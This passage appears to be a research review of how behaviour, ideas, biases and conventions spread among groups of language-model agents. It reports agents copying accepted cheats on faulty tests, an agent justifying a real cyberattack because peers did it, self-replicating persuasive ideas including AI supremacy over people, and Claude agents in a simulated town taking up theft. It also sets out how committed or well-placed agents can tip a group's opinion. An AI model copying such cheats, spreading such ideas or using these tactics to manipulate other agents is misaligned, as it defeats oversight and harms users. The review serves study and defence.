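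The experiments also give a rough measure of recovery. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect had stayed in the first agent's context. Warnings from honest agents also helped, holding cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, but they worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

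Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This result is a poor basis for ranking companies, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Copying also happens outside experiments. Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, quotes an OpenAI agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack with the words "peers doing it".

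### Ideas that ask to be passed on

Agents copy a cheat because it is useful to them. Other text spreads because it contains instructions to pass it on, and Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that prompts can copy themselves from agent to agent in this way. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas persuasive enough that agents adopt them and pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people.

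In the main test, two agents exchanged messages, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. An agent that had adopted the idea then met a new partner, so at every step the idea could spread only if it had been saved in a file. The researchers selected versions that spread well, and the most successful ones included a request to take some concrete action. Agents that had written such an idea into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file did so in only 17%, mostly because they never raised the subject again. At these rates, the number of agents carrying an idea grows if each carrier meets at least two other agents in the first case, or six in the second.

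These figures come from conditions that favoured the idea, since the agents had little else to do and could rewrite their own instructions. Agents with tasks often forgot to pass it on. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted entirely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention, messages alone were not enough to keep an idea spreading. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas, but none was very successful.

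Ideas often changed when agents put them in their own words. One began as a claim about American technological dominance and ended as a remark about depending on Linux computers. It spread just as well after its original meaning was lost, so an observer searching for the original idea would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped spreading.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's instructions, gave almost complete immunity, even against versions the researchers had developed to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded their partners to delete the idea, so recovery spread instead. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present threat limited. Anderson describes it as easy to mitigate for now, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really catch on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also warn that once an idea has reached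 much of a network, operators may have to reset most of the affected agents at once, or the rest will spread it again.

### Associations that a reader would not notice

A warning works if agents can recognise what it describes, but a bias can pass between agents in text that never mentions it, as Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) showed in *Thought Virus*. They gave the first of six agents a hidden leaning towards a particular animal, and each agent then talked only with the next, about something else. When the animal was the lion, on average the first agent afterwards named it as its favourite 427 times as often as a model that hadn't had the conversation, and the sixth agent did so 3.1 times as often.

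Unrelated conversation also shifted the answers, so those multiples overstate the effect of the chosen association. Compared with conversations that carried no chosen association, the effect was still statistically detectable in the sixth agent for three of the ten animals. In a second test, with three agents, the researchers tried associations that made the first agent more or less truthful. Accuracy differed between the two kinds by 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third. With either kind, the third agent's accuracy was more than four points below the model's normal score, so the conversation itself affected accuracy about ten times as much as the hidden bias did.

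Anderson considers this route much harder to filter or monitor than an openly stated idea, which seems right. But the evidence comes from two small open models, and each agent in a chain has only one new reader, so the bias could not spread to several agents at once. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks built around a central agent to be more vulnerable, but they did not test one.

### Claude agents among other models

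The most widely told example of agents picking up bad behaviour from other agents comes from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, that ran for up to 15 days. The agents could talk, vote and earn the energy they needed to survive. They could also steal, punch and set fires, although the rules forbade it. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on one model, while the fifth town used a mixture of models.

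*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account, reports that a town of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents recorded no crimes, while a town that mixed Claude agents with others recorded 352 crimes and the deaths of seven of its ten agents. The Claude agents in the mixed town took up intimidation and theft. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil told the magazine *Shaastra*, for its report *how ai agents societies evolve*, that a hug tends to lead to more hugs within the hour, and that crimes spread in the same way.

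The runs support the modest claim that a model that commits no crimes among copies of itself may commit some alongside other models, since one clear case is enough to show that this can happen. They don't establish how often it happens, because the figures come from what Emergence AI calls "one representative run". The company ran each town several times and says the overall course of each was consistent, but that doesn't establish that the Claude agents behaved the same way each time. The 352 crimes also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because one early theft in a town can set off many later ones.

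The cause is even less certain. Agents in the mixed town faced theft, violence and a struggle for energy, so a Claude agent that stole may have been copying its neighbours, which would be contagion, or it may have been retaliating against them or trying to stay alive. A burst of crimes within an hour is not enough to show copying, since a fight would produce one too. Emergence AI says that it is not making causal claims about the models. A better test would keep the attacks and shortages the same in two sets of mixed towns, and in one set hide from the Claude agents any crime not aimed at them. If the Claude agents stole just as often in that set, copying would not explain the thefts.

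## How groups get stuck on opinions their members do not favour

If all the agents in a group lean towards the same opinion, conformity to the majority usually strengthens that leaning. But if most of them happen to start with the opposite opinion, conformity works against the leaning. The group may then stay where it started, with each agent holding an opinion it would probably drop if the others were evenly divided.

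### One agent and an invented majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. His subjects often went along with the actors. Researchers can easily run the same test on a language model, because they can write the other participants' answers into its prompt.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, asked 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 405B switched to a wrong answer on 10% of the questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-4o on 24% and Gemma 2 27B on 40%. Larger models usually switched less often. The rate was 95% for Qwen2 7B and 29% for Qwen2 72B, which is ten times larger.

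The loss also depended on the group's record. Across the largest models of five series, it averaged 23.5% when the six agents had no history, 31.3% when they had been right in earlier rounds, and 47.2% when they had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. In the last case, an agent that drops a correct answer because an unreliable group endorses it is moving away from the majority, though Weng and colleagues still count this as conformity.

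Models often did not acknowledge the group's influence on their answers. When the researchers asked about cases in which a model had changed its answer to match the others, or had reacted against their record, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260.

An agent's confidence in its own answer explains much of the variation in how readily it switches to another. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured the probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to each possible answer, then showed it one peer's choice. The model switched to a different answer 48% of the time on average when the peer chose the model's second most probable answer, and 29% of the time when the peer chose its least probable one. It also switched more readily when it was less confident in its first choice.

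With several peers, whether agents switched also depended on how the peers' answers were presented. Agents shown counts or percentages mostly switched when more peers disagreed with them than agreed. When they saw each peer's answer individually, they tended to keep their own answer once three peers agreed with them, however many disagreed.

Newer models conform too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families to fill the blank in a sentence, 100 times each. They then offered each model a choice of words and told it that other participants had all picked one it favoured less. With ten such participants, the models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes written it themselves, 30 points more often if they had never written it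 but it meant nearly the same as their favourite, and no more often if it changed the meaning of the sentence. Five participants had nearly the same effect as ten.

A majority can therefore easily move a model between answers it rates as plausible, but can hardly move it towards one it rates as absurd. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that an attacker could get round this by leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, and their results come from only ten sentences.

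Cho and colleagues also ran groups of five in which every agent answered, saw the other four answers and then revised its own. On factual questions, agents changed 63% of their answers under conditions chosen to strengthen conformity and 36% under conditions chosen to weaken it. Yet the groups that changed more answers were unanimous less often, on 54% of questions compared with 69%, possibly because all five agents revised at once, so two that disagreed could swap answers. Experimenters have to let agents respond to one another repeatedly to find out where a group settles.

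### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and a few were trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta".

Each run had 50 agents, all using the same model and each starting with one of the two opinions. At every step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents, each with a random name and the opinion it supported. The agent had to reply with only the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own current opinion. The prompt contained no request to agree and offered no reward for agreeing.

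Whether a group gets stuck depends on both the model and the topic. With Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always ended on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification, some groups ended on it and others on self-identification. When 45 started on it, nearly every group ended on it. On energy, Gemma groups always ended on renewables, even when nearly all the agents began on fossil fuels. Groups using Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

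### The rule behind each reply

De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fits nearly all these choices. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, meaning the number of agents on side A minus the number on side B, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. The probability that the next agent chooses A is

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

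The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1 as support for A grows. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

*β* measures conformity. Suppose three quarters of a group support A and the agents have no preference of their own. With *β* = 1, the next agent picks A 73% of the time, slightly less than A's current share, so the majority tends to shrink. With *β* = 2, it picks A 88% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. When agents have no preference, a majority can last only if *β* is above 1.

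The number *h* measures bias, on the same scale as *m*. An agent with *h* = 0.2 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would to a group in which 60% support A. It becomes indifferent only when 60% of the group support B.

### Where the trap begins

A group is at rest when agents choose A, on average, exactly as often as the group already supports it. The balance among new choices is 2*P*(*m*) − 1, so the condition is

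*m* = tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)).

When *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent facing an even split picks its favoured side, A, 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split moves to about 99% support for A. The equation has two other solutions. One is *m* = −0.87, where about 94% of the group support B. An agent that sees this majority picks B 94% of the time, so the majority for B persists even though every member favours A. The other solution, at about 71% support for B, is the threshold between groups that move towards A and groups that settle on B. At 65% support for B, the next agent picks B only 60% of the time, so the majority for B shrinks. At 90%, it picks B 92% of the time, so the majority grows.

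As the bias towards A gets stronger, the watershed and the trapped state move closer together. The trap disappears when they meet. At that point the curve of tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) only touches the line *m*, so both have the same slope:

*β*(1 − *m*²) = 1, which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*).

Putting this value into the resting condition and solving for *h* gives the largest bias that still allows a trap:

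*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 2, *h*<sub>c</sub> is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.2 is below this limit, so the group can get stuck. With a bias of 0.3 it would always return to A.

| Conformity *β* | Largest bias that allows a trap, *h*<sub>c</sub> | How often an agent with that bias picks its favoured side at an even split |
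|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

The last column shows that testing agents under balanced conditions can mislead. With *β* = 3, an agent can pick A more than nine times in ten when the others are evenly split and still belong to a group stuck on B.

The trap is permanent only in an infinitely large group. Replies are partly random, so any finite group can escape by chance. In the example with *β* = 2, a trapped group of 50 has about 47 agents on side B, and that number would have to fall to about 35 before the pull reversed. Such a run of chance replies is less likely in larger groups.

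### How many opinions can trap a group

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the boundary. De Marzo and colleagues report about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 mini (which they call "Gemini" and "ChatGPT"), two small models run with little or no reasoning. To check the theory, they tested 20 pairs for each of the nine models, starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the favoured one.

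The percentages are less certain than the mechanism. Five versions of the prompt all produced the same S-shaped curve, but rewording the prompt could shift *β* and *h* enough to move a pair across the boundary. The share of trapped pairs also depends on which 100 pairs the researchers chose.

In the paper's title, "misalignment" means that a group settles on the opposite of what it would have reached from an even start. A group that leans towards cats but gets stuck on dogs would count as misaligned, and on many of the political pairs, people disagree about which side is right. The experiment shows that a majority can override a model's own leaning on what it says it supports. It did not test whether a majority can make agents carry out a harmful task they would otherwise refuse. The bias *h* is estimated from replies to lists of other agents' opinions, and an agent asked the same question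 alone might answer differently.

NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, reports that groups can also go against their members' preferences in naming games, where pairs of agents earn a reward for choosing the same word. The next section covers these games.

### Pushing a group over and letting go

A group that starts evenly divided will seldom settle on the opinion its members do not favour on its own, because their bias favours the other one. Committed agents, which support one opinion whatever the others do, can make it do so. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 of them to a group of 50 Gemma agents that had settled on gender self-identification. The 50 moved to the other opinion and stayed there after the 35 had left. For renewable energy, even 225 committed agents shifted the group only until they left.

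Thirty-five committed agents added to a group of 50 make up 41% of the combined group, which is a large minority. According to the paper, fewer than 10% were enough in some cases, for opinion pairs well inside the trapped region. Across models and topics, the tipping points predicted from *β* and *h* matched the observed ones well on average, with some scatter. An attacker who could measure how a model's agents respond to a majority could therefore estimate how many committed agents the attack would need.

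The same equations give the tipping points for the example with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. Moving 50 agents from their favoured side to the other takes about 20 committed agents. Bringing them back takes only about three, because the group's own bias pushes in the same direction. In theory, then, freeing a trapped group may take far fewer committed agents than trapping it did.

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The researchers demonstrated it by starting with 30 committed agents on one side, gradually reducing the number to zero, building up to 30 on the other side, and then reversing the process. On the gender pair, the number of committed agents at which the 50 ordinary agents switched depended on the direction of the change. With no committed agents present, the ordinary agents could hold either opinion, depending on which side had last pushed them. The agents had no memory,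 but each one read the others' current opinions, which still reflected the earlier push.

### Larger groups and more capable models

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026), isolated conformity by removing the bias. It used the same procedure with ten models and two meaningless letters as the options, which the program swapped at random to cancel any preference between them. Every group started evenly divided. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, after each agent had replied about ten times. Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

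For most models, *β* fell as the group grew, but larger groups need a higher *β* to reach unanimity. Under the formula, an agent dissents with a probability of about *e*<sup>−2*β*</sup> even when everyone else agrees, so a group of *N* agents has on average about *N* × *e*<sup>−2*β*</sup> dissenters at any time. This number is less than one only if *β* is above ½ ln *N*, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

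A model's critical group size is the size at which its *β* falls to this level. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still well above this level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Critical size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

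A group too large to reach unanimity can still get stuck, because a trap requires only that *β* be above 1 and the bias small enough. With *β* = 2, for example, a group of 1,000 would be far beyond its critical size, yet it would settle with about 979 agents on one side and 21 on the other.

De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, the estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 250 relationships. The comparison is loose, since choosing the more common of two letters involves no relationships. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said that the study found "a basic ingredient" of cooperation but did not show that agents could work together on complex tasks.

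The two studies disagree about the effect of group size. In the later study, De Marzo and colleagues tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 on three political topics. As groups grew, conformity stayed level or rose slightly and bias tended to weaken, so larger groups would get stuck at least as easily as smaller ones. Newer models may handle long lists better, and the political options may also matter, but no experiment has separated these two explanations for the disagreement.

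Larger models were more independent in the tests by Weng and colleagues but followed majorities more closely here. The likely explanation is that those tests used reasoning questions, which have correct answers. A stronger model is more often sure of the correct answer, which has the same effect as a large *h*. When the choice is between two arbitrary letters, neither is correct, and the only information in the prompt is the list of other agents' choices. If so, greater ability would protect groups on questions they can check but make them more likely to follow a majority on matters of taste or policy.

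### Reasons, memory and a partial view

All these groups worked under unusually simple conditions. Agents had only two options, so none could propose a compromise or decline to choose. They replied with a single opinion and no arguments, so an agent with a good reason to disagree with the majority could not share it.

Adding arguments makes some difference. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents discussed a question for eight rounds, and each message gave a position and one reason for it. With two of the four models, an initial majority weakened or lost its lead in up to 11 or 12% of groups. On mathematics problems, wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved groups towards the political right. El and colleagues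 ran no matching groups without reasons, so their results do not show how many stuck groups arguments would free. The results suggest that arguments help most where agents can check them.

An agent that remembered its earlier opinion might stick to it, which would make a group harder to move to an opinion its members do not favour, but also harder to move back. An agent that remembered how often the others had been right could discount an unreliable majority, although the tests by Weng and colleagues show that such distrust can also lead an agent to reject a correct answer. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says that adding goals or rewards should make agreement easier to reach.

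Finally, every agent saw the opinions of the whole group, which few real systems would allow. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) argues that a formula for one average agent works well when all agents react to the same overall figure, but can fail in groups of any size when each agent reacts only to its neighbours. In such a network, one cluster might stay stuck on an opinion while the other agents changed theirs.

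Attackers can also exploit partial visibility. An agent responds to the balance of opinion it sees, so a few committed agents can look like a majority if they post more often than others.

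## How agents form shared conventions

Suppose many agents exchange records in pairs, and each agent may label a field either "date" or "day". Either label works if both partners use it. An agent that has agreed on "date" with one partner may next meet a partner that uses "day", so agreement within pairs does not guarantee agreement across the group. No agent can see how many others use each label, whereas the agents in the previous section read everyone's opinion before giving their own.

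### The naming game

Researchers study this problem with a model called the naming game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes its standard form. Every agent starts with an empty list of words. At each step, a random speaker says a word to a random listener. If the word is already on the listener's list, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Eventually the whole group uses one word, after a number of meetings proportional to *N*<sup>3/2</sup> for *N* agents. A group a hundred times larger therefore needs a thousand times as many meetings, or ten times as many per agent.

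*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) adapted the game for language models. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a fixed pool without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then learns its partner's choice and adds the round to its memory, which covers its last five rounds. The program then repeats the process with a new pair.

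The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so an agent has no reason to think its partner changes. The agent earns points only for matching its current partner. The program shuffles the pool of words before every choice, so no word benefits from always being listed first.

### Four agents and two letters

Flint Ashery and colleagues published the choice probabilities of Llama 3.1 70B for the opening rounds of a game with the letters Q and M. An agent with no memory picks M 51% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. After one match, it repeats the letter at least 99% of the time. After one mismatch, it switches to its partner's letter at least 95% of the time. Here is one way the first four meetings could go among agents A, B, C and D:

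| Meeting | One agent | The other agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with no memory, happens to pick M | B, with no memory, happens to pick M | Match |
| 2 | B repeats M (99% likely) | C, with no memory, happens to pick M | Match |
| 3 | C repeats M (99% likely) | D, with no memory, happens to pick Q | Mismatch |
| 4 | D switches to M (95% likely) | A repeats M (99% likely) | Match |

A, B and D will now each pick M at least 99.9% of the time, although M got ahead only by coincidence. But C met Q in its last round and would pick Q 84% of the time.

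A lead for M grows because agents take older rounds into account as well as the latest one. Suppose C picks Q and meets A, which picks M. Two of C's three partners and two of A's three have then chosen M, so both agents will pick M next if they follow the majority in their memory. If they copied only their last partner, they would swap letters, and the number favouring M would stay the same. The published figures for the opening rounds cover at most two rounds of memory, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 agents with full memories that stray from an established M soon return to it.

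Early coincidences in favour of Q would have pushed agents towards Q by the same process, but less strongly. An agent that plays M against Q and then Q against M has an 85% chance of picking M next. With the letters swapped, it has only a 45% chance of picking Q. Averaged over the most likely histories, the probability that an agent picks M is 51% in its first round, 49% in its second and 56% in its third. Someone who tested a single agent without a history would therefore find no clear preference, and someone who stopped after the second round would wrongly predict Q.

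### Agreement in groups of 24

Most of the experiments used groups of 24 agents and a pool of ten letters. Groups running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by round 15, with each agent having one or two meetings per round on average. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents agreed in about the same number of rounds. Groups running on the older Llama 2 70B took longer.

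Some letters became the convention far more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters would each have won equally often. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 agents, which showed no significant preference among the ten letters when they had no memory. Collective bias is the term for a group preferring an option that its members do not prefer when tested alone.

The effect is easier to measure in the game with only Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference at the start, yet the agents settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet they settled on M in 26 of 40, which is weak evidence of a bias because a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions also developed a bias,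 so this training cannot be the only cause.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggested that the agents may instead have been reproducing published research that was in their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

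Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned believed they were facing a single partner. In that case, an agent should stick to the first letter that works. If agents with changing partners did this rigidly, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. An agent also can't predict which letter will win just from knowing the game. Llama 3.1 groups that start out agreeing on Q even switch to M without outside pressure, contrary to the textbook advice to keep a convention that works. These are good arguments that the bias arises in play, but they are less decisive about agreement itself, which an agent could reach partly by following familiar advice.

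Copies of one model may also agree because they favour the same names from the start. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve open models, ten of which formed conventions. When each agent received the names in its own random order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth sometimes failed to agree. Bin Tareaf concludes that agreement came mostly from a shared preference among the names, with some real negotiation once shuffling had disrupted it. However, Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start. A shared starting preference also cannot explain why agents that began at 51% ended with 40 wins out of 40.

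Bin Tareaf's results also depended on details that should not matter, such as the format of the prompt. Phi-3-mini formed a convention in 90% of runs when its prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, and in none when the same description appeared as a table.

### Eleven word pairs

Two letters are too few to show how bias varies. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026), by partly the same team, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) on eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Points and memory length stayed the same, and all agents in a group ran on the same model.

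Calling a model at every meeting would be impractical for large groups. But when an agent chooses between two words and remembers five rounds, its memory can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers gave the model each state once, recorded how likely it was to choose each word, and then had simulated agents draw their choices from these probabilities. According to the university's announcement by Quadir, this allowed groups of up to a million agents.

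The shortcut appears sound. In the study's preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memory states. The two differed significantly in four states, when chance alone would produce about three. In three test cases, live groups agreed on each word about as often as simulated ones.

Interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

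| Effect | Model and word pair | One agent without memory | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies a bias | Llama 3.1, "American" and "Mexican" | Leans towards "Mexican" | Choose "Mexican" more often than single agents do |
| Creates a bias | GPT-4o, "White" and "African" | Neutral | Favour "African" |
| Reverses a bias | Llama 3.1, "straight" and "gay" | Leans towards "straight" | Favour "gay" from six agents upwards |

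The standard naming game, with a fixed bias built into each agent, can only amplify that bias. For a group to create or reverse a bias, its agents' preferences must depend on what they remember, as in the example with Q and M. A single agent's preference therefore does not reliably predict the group's. For "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly identical preferences, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

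In another test, agents could give a short reason for each choice, and their partners could remember it. Groups still developed biases that their members lacked, and these biases still grew with group size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals still occur when agents give reasons.

### An equation for very large groups

In a very large group, chance differences between agents average out, and one set of equations describes what happens. Number the possible memory states and let *x*<sub>*k*</sub> be the fraction of agents in state *k*. Then

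d*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*).

The left side is the rate at which the fraction changes. The term −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> is there because each agent in state *k* gets a new memory state at its next meeting. The double sum adds up the ways of arriving in state *k*. An agent in state *i* meets one in state *j* with probability *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>, and *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the meeting leaves the first agent in state *k*. The stored choice probabilities determine every *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*). Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the population average instead of particular neighbours.

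The group is at rest when agents enter and leave each state at the same rate. One resting point is full agreement on the first word, where every memory contains only that word, and another is full agreement on the second. A resting point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Near each resting point, a small disturbance changes roughly as *e*<sup>*λt*</sup>, so it dies out if the number *λ* is negative and grows if *λ* is positive.

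The preprint lists these numbers for every model and pair. For Llama 3.1, *λ* is 0.255 at agreement on "straight" and −0.060 at agreement on "gay", so a large group cannot stay agreed on "straight". For GPT-4o, *λ* is −0.616 at "White" and −0.918 at "African". Both agreements are stable, so a large group's starting point decides which one it reaches. The starting points that lead to an agreement are its basin of attraction. A large GPT-4o group whose agents all have empty memories starts in the basin of "African", so it ends up agreeing on that word.

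For the pair "less" and "more", Llama 3.1 has a positive *λ* both when all agents agree on "less" and when all agree on "more", so large groups keep using both words indefinitely. Small groups can agree by chance.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues ran the GPT-4o game with "White" and "African" until 100,000 groups of each size had agreed. The table's last column gives a rough calculation for comparison.

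| Agents in the group | Groups that agreed on "African" | Rough calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The calculation treats the agents' first choices as independent coin tosses and assumes that a group ends on "White" if fewer than 40% of them are "African". The usual bell-curve approximation puts this at about 26% of groups of ten, 2% of groups of 100 and almost no groups of 1,000. The 40% threshold was chosen because it fits the results well, and real groups also fluctuate after their first choices, so the calculation doesn't measure where the basin ends. It does show that the pattern can arise without any change in the agents themselves. A small group can end up in the other basin by chance, but random differences between first choices nearly cancel out in a large group.

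Above a threshold size, all groups that reach agreement settle on the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that group size can therefore determine whether a convention counts as a norm. The other word may be just as stable once a group has adopted it, but above the threshold, groups that start with empty memories never adopt it.

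Groups in which every agent sees all the others can instead fail to reach unanimity beyond a critical size, as the previous section described. One reason is that each agent has more to read as the group grows. In the naming game, an agent reads five rounds whether the group has ten members or a million, so its task doesn't get harder.

The two kinds of study also define agreement differently. Flint and colleagues count a group as agreed once 98% of recent meetings end in a match, which allows about 1% of choices to differ. A group of 1,000 with ten dissenters would pass that test but fail one that requires unanimity. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the stricter definition, and nobody has run both games with the same models and definition.

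### How many committed agents it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then introducing committed agents that always chose the other. For all four models, M was the stronger letter, the one groups usually reached on their own. The table shows how many committed agents overturned each convention.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
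|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. The language models here range much more widely, and at 67% the committed agents are no longer a minority. The comparison between language models is rough because Llama 3 played in a larger group with a shorter memory, and each figure rests on ten runs or fewer. For the other three, the switch also had to happen within 30 rounds, so fewer committed agents might have succeeded with more time.

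In these games any agent could meet any other. Real agents more often deal with the same few partners, while a few agents deal with many. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored probabilities of the same four models to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The winning word usually stayed the same. With GPT-4o, however, "she" won at least 95% of runs when everyone could meet, but when each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

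Agreement usually took longer when agents had fixed partners, up to twelve times as long. But fixed partners also let large groups of Llama 3.1 agents agree on "young" or "old", which these groups never did when any agent could meet any other. The groups failed again when the program reshuffled partners before every meeting, so their agreement depended on repeated contact between the same agents.

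The position of committed agents mattered even more. In a network of 10,000 agents with very unequal numbers of partners, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when the researchers placed them at random, 3% when they placed them at the best-connected points and 35% when they placed them at the least connected. Tests in which any two agents can meet cannot reveal this difference, because all positions are equivalent. For most models, such tests also overestimated how many committed agents a networked group could withstand. Llama 3.1 was an exception, as overturning its stronger words took a median of 24% when any two agents could meet and 31% when each agent had four partners.

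### When a convention does harm

Most conventions are useful. Agents that share a name for a field or a format for their messages make fewer mistakes, and it rarely matters which one they chose. Flint and colleagues explicitly distinguish collective bias from misalignment with human values. They measure the gap between an agent's preference and its group's choice, without taking a position on which choice is better. A group that settles on "gay" in a word-matching game has not expressed a view about anyone or harmed anyone.

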